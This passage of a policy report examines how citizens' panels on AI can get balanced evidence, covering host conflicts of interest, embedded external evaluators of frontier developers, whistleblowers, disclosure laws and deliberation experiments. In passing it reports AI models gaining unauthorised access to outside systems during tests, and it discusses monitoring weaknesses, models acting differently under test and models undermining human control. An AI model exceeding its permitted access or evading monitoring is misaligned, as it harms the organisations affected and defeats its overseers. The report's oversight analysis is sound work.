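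The host's interest also affected how it presented the results. In the approved text, a new federal office for AI would define and carry out a policy that respects human rights and Swiss values, and research funding is a separate proposal. *AI, good servant, bad master*, the EPFL AI Center's news item about the report, describes the office as a means "to secure long-term research funding". Someone probably merged the two neighbouring proposals by mistake while shortening them, but a reader who saw only the news item would think that citizens wanted a government office to fund researchers.

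A university with a conflict of this kind can still host panels. Schild interviewed members of a German panel on AI and freedom, for which a research centre asked 40 randomly selected residents of Baden-Württemberg to help shape future research on AI. The centre had an obvious interest in the subject, but it could also act on the answers itself. A host that wants to ask about national policy could invite an academic from an institution without its own AI model to give the introduction. Members could vote separately on any proposal that would benefit the host, after hearing somebody propose another use for the money. Demoscan, the association that designed and ran the Swiss discussions, could have arranged this. It already handled the facilitation instead of EPFL, though two of its organisers also worked at the University of Geneva.

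### Ties between universities and AI companies

EPFL is fairly open about its company partners. Swisscom (2025) announced in May 2025, six months before the assembly, that it had joined the Swiss National AI Institute. The EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI* now also lists Google, a private bank and a watchmaker as members of the institute, and Sony as a partner of EPFL. It says the collaboration with Google builds on funding from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and supports work on subjects that include the evaluation of generative models, which Google itself develops.

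Companies also look to universities for staff. The EPFL AI Center's *Industry Partnership Program* offers companies access to its laboratories, internships, "targeted recruitment" and greater visibility. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Industry Partnerships* adds multi-year research projects, donations to fellowship programmes and jointly managed research funds. Two EPFL doctoral students won Google fellowships in 2026. Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada now go into industry, so a professor there or in Lausanne has a legitimate reason to stay on good terms with companies that may hire their students.

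Some of these ties have little bearing on a citizens' panel. Pulse 2.0's *Google.org Names 12 Awardees For $20 Million AI For Science Fund* lists EPFL's plasma centre as a recipient for work on data from fusion experiments, which seems unlikely to affect a lecture on chatbots. This evidence also doesn't show that Salathé or Baranova took company money, or that a company influenced what they told the members. EPFL is a single institution with an unusually strong AI programme. Its partnerships illustrate the forms a tie can take, but a law faculty or a small university may have none of them.

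The witness form in the previous section would pick up a grant to a speaker's own team, but it could easily miss company support for an institute the speaker belongs to. A university that hosts a panel should therefore fill in its own form, covering company gifts, contracts, donated computing and any professors who also hold a post at a company. The form should include amounts, dates and conditions, because a convener would learn more from these than from a list of partners. If the university cannot say how much of its AI budget comes from developers, it should tell the panel's members that too.

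Swiss researchers are less dependent on companies for computing power. The supercomputing centre committed more than 10 million hours of processor time on its Alps machine to Apertus and related models, and no AI developer could withdraw that time if a professor criticised the company. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* records a further 20 million francs from the group of federal institutions that includes EPFL. It also lists industry partnerships and donations as funding sources, so the researchers are only partly independent of companies.

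### What the members' ratings can show

Thirty-nine members of the assembly filled in an exit survey. They gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, the University of Geneva and Demoscan together 9.4, and the facilitators 10.1. They also reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The organisers found this change statistically significant, but their summary does not give its size.

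The neutrality score is some evidence against open bias. If EPFL's staff had spent four days promoting Apertus, some of the 39 members would surely have noticed and marked them down. But a member who arrived knowing little about AI had no way to tell that an important argument was missing, even if they could tell whether a speaker was pushy or dismissive. The same limit applies to the 9.7 that members gave the facilitators for taking opposing arguments into account, because the facilitators could only do this with arguments that somebody had raised. If the members shared the respondents' trust in universities, they may also have been slow to suspect a university of bias.

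The more favourable view of AI is just as hard to interpret. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note that earlier deliberative polls also increased optimism about AI, and Belgian members became more optimistic after a quite different programme. Any such event would therefore probably produce a rise, and the news that November may explain part of this one.

The organisers could have found out how much the news contributed by comparing the members with the 137 of the 177 volunteers who did not take part. These volunteers had been just as willing to spend two weekends at the assembly and had already answered the first questionnaire. If, for example, the members' average opinion of AI rose by 0.8 points and the other volunteers' by 0.3, outside events would account for about 0.3 points of the members' rise and the assembly for the remaining 0.5, after an adjustment for the weighted draw.

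Even that result would not show whether the information was balanced, because a fair lecture and a one-sided one might each raise opinions by half a point. To find out, the organisers would have had to vary the information. They could have divided the 40 members at random, given each half a different introduction and asked for their views before the halves met. With only 20 people in each half, this test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a single lecture, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

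The organisers could have run a better test with the 137 other volunteers by sending each a recorded introduction, either Salathé's talk or one by a critic of public spending on AI models. If all had watched and replied, the test could have detected a smaller difference, of about half a standard deviation. If support for funding Apertus had differed sharply between the two audiences, the organisers would have known that the choice of speaker mattered and could have played both talks to the members.

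### What academics can know about frontier models

University researchers know a great deal about how language models work, and Apertus gives those in Switzerland an unusual advantage because its developers published the training data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training. A researcher can trace a strange answer back to its likely source, or retrain part of the model to see what changes, and show a panel the result. With a commercial model, outsiders usually see only the questions and the answers.

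But Apertus is not a frontier model. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who leads the project with the two EPFL professors, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers have the equivalent of about 6.1 million chips between them. If those chips are roughly comparable to the ones used for Apertus, the companies could supply its 10 million hours of processor time in less than two hours. Some abilities and faults may appear only in much larger models, or after kinds of training that companies keep secret, so what researchers learn from Apertus may not apply to frontier models.

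Few academics have built larger models. Swissinfo, citing the universities' own 2024 announcement of their joint institute, reported that only a few hundred people in the world had the expertise to develop the largest ones. A professor who has never worked with these models may still be an excellent teacher. The table below lists some questions that panel members might ask such a professor.

| Member's question | What a university researcher can offer |
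|---|---|
| How does a chatbot produce an answer? | A full explanation, with an open model to demonstrate it |
| What was the model trained on? | For Apertus, the documented data; for most commercial models, an informed guess |
| Does a chatbot on sale today treat French speakers worse? | The researcher's own test, as long as the company does not change the model afterwards |
| What did an unreleased model do in the company's safety tests? | Whatever the company has published or disclosed |
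| Could future models escape human control? | A judgement, with the reasons why other specialists disagree |

The last question mattered in Switzerland, where 63 per cent of survey respondents worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. An expert on today's open models can help panel members understand the question but has no special access to companies' internal evidence.

Some academics do get such access, as consultants, visiting researchers or outside testers. They would be better-informed witnesses on frontier models, but confidentiality agreements could limit what they can tell a panel about unreleased ones.

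## Getting information that developers have not published

A university researcher can explain how a language model works, but usually can't tell a panel what happened in a company's latest safety tests. A convener who needs such facts can try several other channels. Each provides some information from the companies, but in each somebody can withhold part of it.

| Channel | What a panel can learn | Who can hold things back |
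|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Whatever the company chooses to answer | The company |
| Independent evaluators | Findings about internal tests, models and procedures | The company, by limiting access or redacting |
| Former employees | What they saw before they left | The company, through confidentiality agreements |
| Government institutes | Results of the institute's own tests | The government, and companies that grant access |
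| Disclosure required by law | The items that the law lists | Companies and officials, within legal limits |
| International scientific reports | A summary of published research | Mainly the companies, by not publishing |

### Written questions to companies

Written questions cost little, and a convener can send the same ones to several developers and publish the replies side by side, so that a refusal appears next to the answers of the company's rivals. Members could write the questions on their first weekend and read the replies on the next. The Belgian panel's four weeks between weekends would have been enough time for this, but the Swiss panel's 13 days would probably have been too short for a company's lawyers to approve its replies.

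A developer's honest answer may still be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth while assembling material for an outside evaluator, when it came across records that its own search had missed. A panel that asked at the start of August how many incidents there had been would have been told three.

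Companies also give their own interpretation of incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. A panel has less power than Congress to make a company correct itself, so it should ask how the company looked for incidents as well as how many it found.

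### What evaluators can see

An independent evaluator can ask a developer follow-up questions about its written answers. The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used internal Anthropic documents, written answers and interviews with employees.

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that this is insufficient for three reasons. A model may cause harm inside the company long before release. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An evaluator can investigate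 the first two problems only from inside the company.

Developers gave evaluators more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It said it could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.

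Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish their findings, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms vary between assessors. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots.

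| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people, four months |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Access | Like an employee's | A few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Limited by agreed rules |
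| Publication | No veto, but required redactions | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI | May explain the limits of its work publicly |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the terms of the group's access, which it says is not "employee-like". OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish its findings about that model, which are the kind of information a panel has most trouble getting elsewhere. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the findings.

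NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

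EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definite finding. Apollo could discuss the narrowing publicly because its agreement lets it explain the conditions of its work, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

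Panel members need to know about such limits, because an evaluator that reports no problem may have been unable to look in the right place. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A convener should ask any evaluator for the same information before inviting it to speak.

The Belgian, Swiss and Snohomish panels finished before these embedded arrangements began, so none could have used the results. The Swiss panel could have used METR's earlier review, from 2025, which came out four days before the panel's first session.

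### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review from October 2026 shows how much a panel could miss by reading only what a company publishes. Anthropic issues regular reports on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues there that the risk was low. The section includes a list of limitations and a review by Claude. A panel should not mistake Claude's review for an outside opinion, because Claude is Anthropic's own model. The public version of the report has redactions.

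In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight", because the company had engaged them before it introduced employee-like access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed minor wording and clarified some points without altering their conclusions.

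They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

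According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic kept descriptions of some monitoring weaknesses out of the public version so that they would not end up in search engines or in the data used to train models. That is sensible, since a model that learned how to avoid monitoring might do so. But a panel with only the public version would have been misled about the monitoring, though not about the overall level of risk.

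The difference could change a recommendation. Suppose a panel had to decide whether a developer may use its next model internally before outsiders have tested it. Members who read only the public version might conclude that the risk is low and the monitoring fairly good, and allow it. METR's findings are a reason not to allow it. If the risk is low mainly because the current model lacks capability, a more capable model removes the main reason for reassurance.

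To see this, the members would have needed only to hear from METR that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse. A convener should therefore ask evaluators whether the redacted evidence is favorable or unfavorable to the developer, as well as how much of it there is.

### When the evidence itself is secret

METR's next assessment was about speed, and it gave the public less to examine. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

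The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but readers could not have known from the public wording how close the company thought it was. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

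METR's own estimate followed in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and was 1.4 times when the analysis included other developers' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even this team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

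METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion. If METR testified to a panel about this, the members would have to rely on its judgement, and a critic testifying alongside METR could not say much about the evidence either.

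An earlier review shows why members should hear about the evidence and the conclusion separately. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. A company could truthfully tell a panel that METR had endorsed its conclusion without telling members what METR thought of the argument.

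### How independent the evaluators are

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

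The objection that outside evaluators lack a bank supervisor's authority is hard to answer, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement or narrow the next one, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. An evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even if unpaid. METR took no money from Anthropic for its study of research speed, although it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI.

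METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews. It published two strongly critical reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026, one while the company had a right of veto. But outsiders can judge only the published reviews, so they cannot tell how often an evaluator softened a sentence before the company saw it, or decided not to ask for something it expected the company to refuse.

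A convener can rely on evaluators as the best available witnesses on unpublished facts without assuming they are neutral. Evaluators should fill in the same disclosure form as everyone else, with an extra question about who can end their access. Inviting a second evaluator who has no current agreement with the developer would also help. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the first evaluator used a test that others can run on a public model, the second could repeat that part of the work.

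### Former employees and whistleblowers

Former employees know how a developer made decisions, which even a good evaluator may not learn in a few weeks. They can describe whether managers listened to safety staff, what happened when a test delayed a release and which problems colleagues discussed only in private. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and most of them saw only their own part of the company.

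In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI systems. After OpenAI announced its four assessors, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really got employee-level access, and that the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He may well be right, but a panel should bear in mind that a dismissed employee may have a grievance and that a current employee may own shares in the company.

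Such witnesses are probably easier to find than they used to be. Landemore and Tang mention that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Their petition shows what they want but not what they have seen. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more worried than those who stay, so a panel would do better to hear from one person who resigned and one who stayed, if possible from different companies.

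Witnesses who give a panel unpublished information bear the legal risk. Confidentiality agreements may cover much of what a former employee could say, and whistleblower laws give only partial protection. California's law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers inside the company, but a citizens' panel falls into neither group. The European Union's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, but people who go public are protected only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

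A convener should therefore not invite anyone to reveal secrets at a filmed session attended by sixty people. Someone with unreported evidence needs to speak to a lawyer and then to a regulator. The panel can ask the person about matters they have already made public and about how the company generally worked. It can also recommend better protection for people who speak to regulators.

### Government institutes and the Belgian demand

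A government institute with its own technical staff can test models without depending on a company for salaries or permission to publish. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute published this even though it had happened in its own tests, which is a good sign for a panel considering it as a witness.

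A minister can still have reasons to withhold a finding, especially one that embarrasses an ally or threatens an investment. The institute may also need a company's cooperation to test models before release. If the same government runs the institute and convenes the panel, members should also hear from someone outside government.

In the report by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, members of the Belgian panel wrote that governments must have experts available whose expertise is equivalent to industry's. They wanted these experts to be "advisory, neutral, independent and public". Elected officials would make the final decisions and explain how they had used the advice.

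The members mainly argued that the demand would save time. It appears in a passage on making European decisions faster, and they preferred "agile collaboration" to long processes such as expert committees. This preference may conflict with independence, because quick, informal advice tends to leave fewer records, so outsiders can't see who influenced a decision.

The four conditions are also hard to meet together. If "public" means that the experts publish their advice, a company will be reluctant to show them its secrets, and they will know less than its staff. If they may keep secrets, the public has to trust them much as it now has to trust METR. Governments would have to compete with industry for a small number of people. Governments could start with a small permanent team that has a legal right to enter companies and publishes its conclusions and a list of what it withheld.

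### What the law makes developers disclose

Under current law, officials receive more information than the public does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. They must also prepare technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand, and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but its officials must protect trade secrets.

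The Belgian members, whose panel met before the Act was in force, had asked for the EU to be able to verify training datasets. A published summary only partly meets that request, because it describes the data without letting outsiders inspect them. A panel convened by the Commission today would have an unusual advantage, because the Commission may already hold the documents. An official from the AI Office could tell members what kinds of incident developers have reported and how often, without naming a company.

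The United States has no general federal law that makes developers publish their safety tests. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, the leading companies promised only to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part outside evaluators played in it. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

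Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027 the office is to publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents, which would be useful evidence for a panel. But these duties may not last. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law in exchange for federal rules.

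Public records requests helped bring about the Snohomish County assembly, but they don't cover documents that only a private company holds. A convener could get some company documents through a purchasing contract, or schedule the panel after the publication of a legally required report.

### International scientific reports

Scientific reports give members of a citizens' panel a common starting point that no single developer wrote. More than 100 experts worked on the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the work, and over 30 governments and international organisations supported it. The United Nations also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. It is to summarise the evidence once a year without prescribing policy, which suits a citizens' panel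 because its members can then decide what policy to recommend.

Neither body can compel a company to hand over its test results. The experts can describe what researchers and companies have published, show where specialists disagree and point out what information is missing, but they can't supply it. The reports also go out of date quickly because they omit any model released after they are written. If METR is right that one developer's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a ten-month-old report now misses about as much of that progress as a twenty-month-old report would have before.

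Connected by Data has proposed that citizens' assemblies review scientific reports and the results of AI summits, according to a summary by The Living Library. A convener could give members a short extract from a report a week before they meet, then invite one of the report's writers and a specialist who disagrees with it. The writer should mark which statements rely on information from developers that nobody else has checked.

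### Confidential briefings

A convener could also ask a developer or evaluator to brief the members in private. The members would learn more this way, including some facts that can't safely be shared with them otherwise. For example, if a company has found an easy way around a safeguard, publishing the details could do harm that outweighs any good the panel could do.

When a panel relies on secret evidence, the public can no longer check what persuaded its members. People who read a recommendation for stricter rules would have to trust that the evidence was sound, and those who distrusted the panel would suspect that the company had frightened or flattered it. A developer could also share secrets selectively, for example by showing members an alarming fact about a foreign rival and leaving out one about its own monitoring, and nobody else in the room would know enough to object.

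An evaluator who has already seen the company's internal material could reduce this danger by attending the briefing and telling members whether the company selected the material fairly. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer similarly examines secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. The panel could choose the evaluator itself. Members would still have to take one person's word, but that person would have no obligations to the company.

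The convener can also show the public how much a briefing mattered by having members vote on the main proposals immediately before and after it. The organisers would publish both results. If 38 of 60 members supported compulsory outside testing before the briefing and 51 after it, readers would know that the secret material had changed at least 13 votes and that the proposal would have had a majority without it. If support had risen from 25 to 40, the majority would have depended on evidence that the public could not examine, and the panel should say so next to the recommendation.

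Most panels can avoid the problem by asking for less detail. To decide whether a company's monitoring should face outside inspection, members need to know whether staff or models can get around it and roughly how often that has happened, but not how they did it. An evaluator can usually share this information in public, and a convener should ask the developer to agree in writing to its disclosure before the panel begins.

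## Helping members test what witnesses tell them

Some of what members hear will be selective or wrong, however carefully the convener chose the witnesses. Experiments suggest that ordinary people can correct for a slanted presentation, but mainly when they talk to someone who has heard a different one.

### What conversation does to a slanted message

The best-known experiment is *Framing and Deliberation* by the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003). They gave a couple of hundred students and other adults in Minnesota an article about a proposal to limit money in American election campaigns. One version presented the proposal as a threat to free speech, the other as a way to curb special interests. Some participants gave their opinion without talking to anyone. Others first discussed the proposal in small groups whose members had read either the same version or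 different ones.

Participants who had no discussion tended to follow their article, so those who had read about free speech supported the limits less. Discussion among people who had read the same version did not reduce this effect, but it disappeared in the mixed groups. When Druckman and Nelson asked again about ten days later, the effect of the articles had faded anyway, but that is little help to a panel that votes the day after hearing a speaker.

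The unmixed groups were like-minded only in that they had read the same thing. By that standard, sixty people of every age and background who have just listened to the same speaker are also an unmixed group. Choosing a panel by lottery brings together people with different lives, some of whom will think of objections the speaker left out, but it does not give them different information about AI.

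Hearing the other side helps less if that side argues badly. Chong and Druckman (2007) exposed people to competing messages of different strength and found that a strong argument beat a weak one even when people met the weak one more often. Hearing the weak argument could even push people further towards the strong one. A convener who invites one ill-prepared critic for the sake of balance may therefore leave members more convinced by the developer than if no critic had come. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites Chong and Druckman in warning that attempts to change people's minds sometimes backfire. It adds that moderated discussion among people who differ appears to reduce polarisation, even on contested issues, though the evidence comes from face-to-face meetings.

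Members seem to respond to the quality of an argument. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. This is encouraging, but a well-reasoned argument can still start from facts that somebody chose.

The Scottish wind farm juries offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. Roberts and colleagues report that the 47 jurors mostly used their questions to get facts and clear up misunderstandings, and later tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. However, four of the seven witnesses doubted how much jurors could learn, and one thought they had taken in nothing.

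The organisers asked the witnesses to send their slides in advance, but none did. Few witnesses gave the jurors links to other material, and some made unsupported claims. Observers could see that the jurors asked sensible questions, but we cannot tell from this how many false claims the jurors missed.

### Studies of deliberation about AI

Research on AI panels has mostly measured how opinions change rather than whether members can resist a slant. In the best experiment, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024), Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues held two deliberative polls in Norway in 2022. The polls asked whether the government should use AI to settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a back-to-work meeting, and to decide on parole. The researchers approached a random sample of 24,001 people and recruited 207, of whom 118 deliberated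 and 89 served as a control group. The table, taken from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | Deliberated: before | Deliberated: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
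| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Relative to the change in the control group, support for each use rose by 0.8 to 1 point. The effect is substantial, and the control group makes it much better evidence than the Belgian or Swiss questionnaires. But the participants all deliberated under the same programme, so the study can't show how a more critical one would have affected support. Arnesen and colleagues link the greater support to greater knowledge. Participants rated their own knowledge, though, and people who have just heard a confident but one-sided lecture would probably also say they knew more.

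The forum Meta sponsored in 2023 included people who used AI and people who did not. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that the gaps between the two groups generally narrowed as both moved away from their original positions. They may have learned from each other, as in Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, or they may have moved towards the briefing they had all received.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports a newer American poll that also used control groups. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The poll covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers, not generative AI. Like the Norwegian poll, it dealt with uses of AI that many people outside the leading developers can study. Neither poll tested whether a panel could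 correct a developer's account of its own frontier model.

### When nobody in the room knows the missing fact

Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups could correct the slant because the researchers had given the missing argument to half the participants. Most Americans would also recognise that argument once someone mentioned it. On a panel about AI, the missing information may be a test result that no member has heard of.

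If a share *q* of the population knows a fact, the chance that at least one person in a random group of *n* knows it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If one adult in 100 knows the fact, there is a 45 per cent chance that somebody on a panel of 60 knows it, and about an 8 per cent chance that somebody in a small group of eight does. If one adult in 100,000 knows it, the chance for the whole panel is less than one in a thousand. If only a developer's safety team knows it, the chance is practically zero.

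Even a member who knows the fact may not mention it. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), groups tended to discuss the information that everybody already had and neglect what only one person knew. A facilitator can reduce this problem by asking whether anyone has heard something different, but facilitation cannot produce a fact that nobody in the group knows.

Panel members can learn to notice where a fact might be hidden and work out whom to ask about it, even if they can't be expected to find it themselves. For example, with METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, members could not have worked out from the public version what Anthropic had withheld, but they could have noticed the redactions and asked someone who had seen the full text.

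### Procedures and what they cost in hours

The procedure with the best experimental support is to have witnesses who disagree answer the same question. If a developer talks about medicine and a critic talks about electricity, both may be right, and members will have nothing to compare. Roberts and colleagues quote the political scientist James Fishkin, who observed that people feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that the experts disagree. If there is a third serious position, a third witness may be worth the extra time.

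Panel members need preparation before they cross-examine witnesses. The Scottish jurors had no chance to discuss beforehand how to judge evidence, and the project's report recommended an introductory session on this. On their first day, Oregon's panels practise weighing competing arguments and distinguishing disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Members should also have the right to ask a follow-up question, because a practised speaker can easily avoid answering a single question. Warning members about phrases such as "the science says" also helps, because such phrases discourage further questions without giving any evidence.

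In the Norwegian poll, each group voted on which two questions to send to the experts, and a moderator from the research team asked them. This saves time and prevents one talkative person from taking over. But a member who spots a missing fact may be the only one in the group who thinks it important, and a majority vote would eliminate that member's question. Organisers could let each group choose one question by vote and draw the other by lot from the rest.

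Members also need time without witnesses to say what they found convincing and what they did not understand. Most panels already keep witnesses out of the main deliberations, since having them there might make members less comfortable. A short private session works best between the talks and the questions, because members can then still raise their doubts with the witnesses.

Members should be able to question witnesses again if doubts arise later. A 1999 citizens' jury on air quality in Edinburgh brought back four of its nine witnesses for a discussion at the start of the last day. The Scottish wind farm juries used a cheaper method, emailing leftover questions to witnesses between the two Saturdays. Email is good enough for requesting a figure or a source. A witness who gave an evasive answer should return in person or by video, because a written reply gives a company's lawyers time to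 make the answer even more evasive.

If nobody who has spoken can answer, the panel needs another witness. Members' requests are a good way to choose one, but many of the people invited decline. Judging by the Scottish and Canadian juries, a convener should expect to make four or five approaches for each witness who accepts. At two hours each, that is eight to ten hours of staff time.

Finally, a panel can have its own research staff. In Scotland, two organisers acted as "information officers" on the second day. They answered jurors' questions from the handbook and the witnesses' presentations, and sometimes challenged the group when it agreed too easily. Roberts and colleagues report that this helped but could give the officers power over the discussion. Limiting them to existing material kept their own opinions out, but also prevented them from supplying anything the witnesses had omitted.

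A panel on AI would do better with researchers who are allowed to look for new evidence and who take instructions from the members. Members could approve two researchers on the first day, set their tasks by vote and replace them if dissatisfied. The researchers would keep a public log of each question, its answer and the source. They would still depend on developers for unpublished facts, but they could tell members when a developer was the only source for a claim, which a tired panel might not notice.

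The table gives rough estimates for a panel that meets over three weekends. The first row is based on two 15-minute talks and 45 minutes of joint questions, compared with one 15-minute talk and 25 minutes of questions.

| Procedure | Extra time for members | Time for staff or witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed witnesses on the same question | 35 minutes per question | 8–10 hours to find the second witness |
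| Preparing the cross-examination | 30 minutes per question | 2 hours to train facilitators |
| Session without witnesses | 30 minutes per question | None |
| Recalling witnesses | 1 hour, once | 2–4 hours per witness, with travel |
| An extra witness chosen by members | 40 minutes per witness | 8–10 hours |
| Two researchers who answer to members | A few minutes per answer | About 100 hours over six days of meetings |

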